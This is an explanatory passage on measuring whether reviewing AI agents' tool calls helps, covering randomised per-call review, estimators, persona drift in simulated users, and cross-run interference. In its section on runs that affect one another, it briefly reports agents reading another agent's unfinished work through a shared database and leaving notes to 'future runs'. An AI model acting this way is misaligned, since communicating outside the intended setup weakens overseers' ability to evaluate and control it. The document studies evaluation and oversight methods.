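A company that uses agents may also want to know when people should step in during a run. Its logs are a poor guide, because people choose when to step in. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed, mostly when the agent strayed from what they wanted.

Suppose an agent has misunderstood the customer in 500 of 1,000 runs. Without a review, 30% of those runs succeed, compared with 90% of the others. A review raises the success rate of the confused runs to 40% and makes no difference to the others. If people review 80% of the confused runs and 10% of the others, 46% of reviewed runs succeed and 79% of unreviewed ones. Reviews appear to lower success by 33 points, though reviewing every run instead of none would raise it by 5 points.

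Adjusting for the agent's confusion would require a record of it. The log may contain symptoms, such as an odd question to the customer, but not the agent's internal state or everything that made a person suspicious. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for finding the step that caused a failure, notes that most methods rely on what happened in the observed runs. Some researchers instead edit a suspected step and rerun everything after it. This gives stronger evidence, but rerunning can be expensive and may not be possible if the agent has already sent an email or used an outside service.

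We can predict accurately that a run will fail and still not know whether intervening will help. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure. It ranked runs well, scoring 0.94 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. They then used its warnings to interrupt agents, either by undoing the last action or by adding a message. On a set of factual questions, the interruptions cut one agent's success rate from 64% to at most 38.5%, while another agent's rate hardly changed.

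If p is the share of tasks that fail without interruptions, r the share of those failures that interruptions rescue, and d the share of successes that they ruin, then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d

In a pilot with simulated household chores, the agent failed 89% of the time without interruptions (p = 0.89). Interruptions rescued about 12% of those failures (r) and ruined about 56% of the successes (d). Because successes were so rare, the formula still gives a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. (An agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next even without an interruption. This inflates both r and d, but on average it doesn't affect the overall change.) A company can use this calculation to decide whether to turn on the whole warning system, but not to choose which steps are worth checking.

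### A coin at every tool call

Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, randomise individual steps, whereas Agent Arena normally makes one random draw per session. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, such as looking up or cancelling an order, a coin flip determines whether the call runs immediately or goes to a stronger model for review.

The experiment used τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated customers of an online shop. The reviewer sees the shop's policy, the conversation and the agent's proposed tool call, but can't search the shop's database. It can approve the call, replace it, or suggest a question for the customer.

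The program records the proposal before flipping the coin, and the agent's confusion can't affect how the coin lands. Researchers can therefore compare reviewed and unreviewed calls within any group defined by information from before the flip, such as all proposed cancellations. Grouping calls by what happened after the flip, such as whether the call produced an error, would reintroduce selection after assignment.

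A review may change which calls the agent proposes later. This doesn't bias the comparison, because each new proposal gets its own coin flip, but it means the effect of one review depends on what happens to the calls after it.

### What counts as the effect of a review

Imagine that every run contains two calls, one to look up an order and one to cancel it, with these success rates:

| | Cancellation not reviewed | Cancellation reviewed |
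|---|---|---|
| Lookup not reviewed | 50% | 70% |
| Lookup reviewed | 60% | 72% |

Sawarni and colleagues define three effects, which answer different questions.

| Question | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| What does reviewing the lookup add if a coin still decides about the cancellation? | (60 + 72)/2 − (50 + 70)/2 | +6 points |
| What does reviewing the lookup add if nobody reviews the cancellation? | 60 − 50 | +10 points |
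| What does a policy of reviewing both calls add, compared with never reviewing? | 72 − 50 | +22 points |

For a single decision, the general definition is

effect at h = E[ Y(review now, then π) − Y(no review now, then π) | H = h ]

Here H is everything recorded before the coin flip, h is one particular history, and π is the rule for later reviews. The formula gives the effect in the table's top row if π is a coin flip, and in the middle row if π is "never review". A policy's gain comes from comparing whole runs, so it also depends on which histories the policy leads the agent to.

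We can't calculate a policy's gain by adding the effects of separate reviews. Reviewing only lookups adds 10 points and reviewing only cancellations adds 20, but reviewing both adds 22, because the two reviews partly catch the same mistakes. In the trial, reviewing a cancellation adds 16 points on average, not 20, because half the runs have already had a reviewed lookup.

### Weighting each outcome

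For the effect with later reviews still random, Sawarni and colleagues combine weighting with predictions. Let R be 1 if the call gets a review and 0 if not, e the probability of a review, and Y the result of the run. A separate model predicts the chance of success with a review (m₁) and without one (m₀). Each call then gets the value

D = (m₁ − m₀) + (R/e) × (Y − m₁) − ((1 − R)/(1 − e)) × (Y − m₀)

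and the estimate is the average of D over the calls in the group. The first bracket is the predicted effect. The other terms correct it by the amount the prediction missed, and since e is 1/2, each miss counts double to make up for the outcome nobody saw.

Here are four invented calls from different runs, three of which were going well and one badly:

| Run so far | m₁ | m₀ | Reviewed? | Result | D |
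|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Success | 0.1 + 2 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.3 |
| Well | 0.9 | 0.8 | Yes | Success | 0.3 |
| Well | 0.9 | 0.8 | No | Success | 0.1 − 2 × (1 − 0.8) = −0.3 |
| Badly | 0.5 | 0.3 | No | Failure | 0.2 − 2 × (0 − 0.3) = 0.8 |

Both reviewed runs succeeded and only one of the two unreviewed runs did, so the raw difference is 50 points. But by chance, the only run that was going badly was not reviewed. The predictions partly correct for this, so the average of D is lower, at 0.275, or 27.5 points. Four calls are far too few for a real estimate.

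Bad predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. Suppose the true chances of success are 70% with a review and 60% without, and the model wrongly predicts 90% and 50%. Reviewed calls then have an average D of 0.4 + 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = 0, and unreviewed calls 0.4 − 2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.2. Half the calls get a review, so the average is 0.1, which is the true difference. This works because the experimenters know e and train the prediction model on other runs. They also calculate the margin of error from whole runs, because all the calls in a run share one result.

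### Subtracting the later reviews

The other two effects are harder to estimate because few runs in the trial happen to follow the policy in question. If ten more calls follow a decision, only one run in 1,024 will have no later reviews, which is about two runs in 2,280. The sepsis researchers faced the same shortage when they looked for patients whose doctors had agreed with the AI at every step.

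Sawarni and colleagues therefore model the effect of each review as a sum of contributions from recorded features, such as the tool proposed and whether an earlier call failed. They then subtract the estimated effects of later reviews from each run's result.

In the example with two calls, reviewing the cancellation adds 12 points after a reviewed lookup and 20 points after an unreviewed one. If we subtract those amounts from the runs with reviewed cancellations, every run with a reviewed lookup has an expected success rate of 60%, and every run without one has 50%. The difference is the correct 10 points. If we instead used a model in which reviewing a cancellation always has the same effect, we would subtract 16 points in both cases. The averages would then be 58% and 52%, giving an estimated effect of only 6 points.

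The coin flips are enough to estimate the effect with random later reviews, provided the runs don't affect one another. Estimating the effect with no later reviews, or the gain from a policy, also requires the right features in the model. Sawarni and colleagues chose those features by hand, and they acknowledge that their margins of error may be wrong if the model is wrong.

### Results for a shop assistant and a simulated phone

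The τ-bench Retail experiment used 228 tasks, half from the original benchmark and half new variants. Two agents, one based on GPT-5 nano and the other on Claude Haiku 5.5, each ran every task ten times, which gave 2,280 randomised runs per agent.

With GPT-5 nano, reviews increased success both for calls that only read information and for calls that changed an order. The evidence was clear for cancelling orders and changing items, but the interval for changing the payment method included zero. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls made almost no difference on average, although reviewing requests for account details seemed to help.

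For GPT-5 nano, the researchers also checked their modelled policy gains by running nine policies directly, 456 times each. One policy, for example, was to review every request for order details and nothing else. Both methods showed gains for all nine. The two intervals overlapped for every policy, and the direct estimate fell within the modelled interval for eight.

This supports the model, since the direct checks don't depend on its assumptions, but it isn't a very strict test. If half the runs succeed, a success rate based on 456 runs has a margin of error of about 4.6 points, so the direct checks could easily miss a bias of a few points. Randomising still saves many runs, because the same 2,280 randomised runs can estimate the gain from many different policies, whereas the nine direct checks took 4,104 runs.

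ToolSandbox, the other benchmark, has agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. For each agent, Sawarni and colleagues collected 3,096 runs and estimated effects for 49 groups of calls. With GPT-5 nano, reviewing the calls that handle time and calculations raised the score by 1.8 points (95% interval −0.2 to 3.8). Within that group, reviewing the calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised it by 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6).

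The timestamp result is promising but unconfirmed. Even if reviews had no effect, we would expect two or three of 49 such intervals to exclude zero by chance. The estimate is about 2.4 times its standard error, and a strict correction for 49 comparisons would require about 3.3. An effect that stands out among many is also likely to be an overestimate, like the best score among a company's private variants in Chatbot Arena. Sawarni and colleagues recommend testing such results in new trials, with the comparisons chosen in advance.

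Both agents use small models with little reasoning, while the reviewer is a stronger model set to high reasoning. The results therefore show that a strong model can catch some of a weak one's mistakes. They are poor evidence about how review would affect today's best agents, which make fewer simple mistakes and may react differently to being corrected.

### Simulated users who change character

A language model also simulates the customer or phone user in both benchmarks. This allows thousands of conversations to be run, but the simulated person's behaviour may not stay consistent.

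Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe a model playing a 30-year-old man who talks to one of two health coaches. A real man's past would be the same whichever coach he got, but the model may start to play a serious athlete if the coach discusses exercise in technical terms, or somebody less active if the coach speaks more generally.

Write L for the description given to the model, X for the traits it leaves out, and T for the coach. The average rating is then

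E(Y | T = t, L) = Σₓ E(Y | T = t, X = x, L) × P(X = x | T = t, L)

In a randomised trial with people, the last factor would be P(X = x | L), which is the same for both coaches. Suppose 60% of athletes and 80% of less active men are satisfied, whichever coach they get. If the technical coach turns 70% of its simulated users into athletes and the other coach turns 30%, satisfaction will be 66% for the technical coach and 74% for the other. The technical coach will look 8 points worse, although the coaches are equally good.

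Lin and colleagues call this confounding. They use the word broadly, because the experimenter decides which coach each user gets. The comparison correctly measures the change in the simulator's ratings, but part of that change comes from replacing one kind of person with another.

To detect the problem, they ask the simulated users about things the experiment couldn't have changed, such as their citizenship or race. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that it can't influence the main answer. If the answers differ between conditions, the users have drifted. In the coaching example, 70% of users in one group and 30% in the other would say they were already athletes. This check only works with well-chosen questions, because users' athletic history could differ between groups even if their citizenship doesn't.

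To reduce the drift, Lin and colleagues add some of the users' answers to the original description and start again, using the same description in both conditions. They tested this on an opinion survey and on conversations about books and films. Drift fell steadily in the survey and in many of the conversations, but hardly at all for one of the models. Adding general facts such as income and education sometimes increased drift at first, whereas questions closely related to the topic usually helped. The estimated effects also stabilised, but Lin and colleagues had no matching trial with real people to show whether the estimates were correct.

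*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes an experiment that compares reminders at fixed points with reminders that depend on ratings of the conversation so far. It uses 1,200 simulated conversations of 28 turns each. The rating-based reminders go to the users who have drifted most, so the fair comparison is between the assigned conditions.

Drift could affect the review experiments too. A reviewer's question might make the simulated customer more forthcoming than a real one, so some of the benefit of review would come from the simulator. τ-bench gives its simulated customers specific instructions, which probably limits this, but Sawarni and colleagues don't report checking for it.

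A simulated user can also be unrealistic without drifting. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent on τ-bench's retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer, and the agent's success rate ranged from 67% to 76%. They also had real people play the customer in 18 of the tasks. On tasks where the agent had succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time. Part of this second gap may be luck, because the researchers classified tasks from five runs, and an agent with a 20% chance of success on a task fails all five about a third of the time.

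Seshadri and colleagues recommend reporting results with several models playing the customer. For a review experiment, it would also be worth repeating the most important comparisons with a few hundred real people.

### Runs that affect one another

Random assignment doesn't make runs independent if they share files, memory or online services. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that one agent read another's unfinished solution through a shared database of code versions, and that agents left notes addressed to "future runs". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists such interference and updates to the model during the study among the threats that can spoil even a randomised trial.

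The error depends on what carries over from one run to the next. Suppose reviewing a run raises its own chance of success by 10 percentage points, and also raises the next run's by 5 because it leaves the shared database in better order. An experiment that randomises each run separately will measure a gain of 10 points, since reviewed and unreviewed runs benefit equally from earlier reviews. A company that reviewed every run would gain 15. If instead 30% of runs find a finished solution left by an earlier run and succeed whether or not they are reviewed, an effect of 10 points will shrink to 7.

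Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, showed that one run can affect the next even when each seems to start afresh. They replayed a fixed series of actions in which one run asked an online service to change a value and then ended. The service made the change after a short delay, by which time the next run had begun. This altered the next run's score in 150 of 200 pairs of runs, including every pair with a delay. The problem never occurred when they gave each run its own storage, or when they waited for the change to finish and then checked that they had restored the original value. They built the delays and the shared storage on purpose, so the result doesn't show how common the problem is.

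The same delay can also make the score wrong for the run that caused it. If the evaluator checks the result as soon as the agent stops, a change that is about to succeed counts as a failure. Casheekar and Tangirala propose listing everything that is unfinished or could still affect another run, and calling a result final only when nothing on the list can change it. The list will leave out anything that monitoring doesn't detect.

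They also reviewed the public documents for ten benchmarks. The documents for eight clearly explained how data is reset or deliberately kept between runs, but those for six didn't mention what happens to unfinished work. Unfinished work isn't a problem in τ-bench or ToolSandbox, because their simulated tools finish each change before the agent continues. Tests on live websites would need much more careful checks.

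Sometimes experimenters can't prevent one run from affecting later ones. *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026) deals with ordinary programs tested on one machine, where each run alters the machine's hidden state. Its method accepts this interference and assumes that the difference between two programs stays the same whatever state the machine is in. The assumption may be reasonable if a busy machine slows both programs by two seconds, but it is much less plausible for agents with a shared memory, because a solution left by an earlier run helps only an agent that reads it.

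For agents meant to remember earlier work, Casheekar and Tangirala recommend treating each connected series of runs as one unit. An experimenter could randomly assign a review policy to each series and compare the averages. Grouping 2,280 runs into series of ten would leave only 228 units to compare, but the result would include the effect of whatever the agent carries over from one run to the next.
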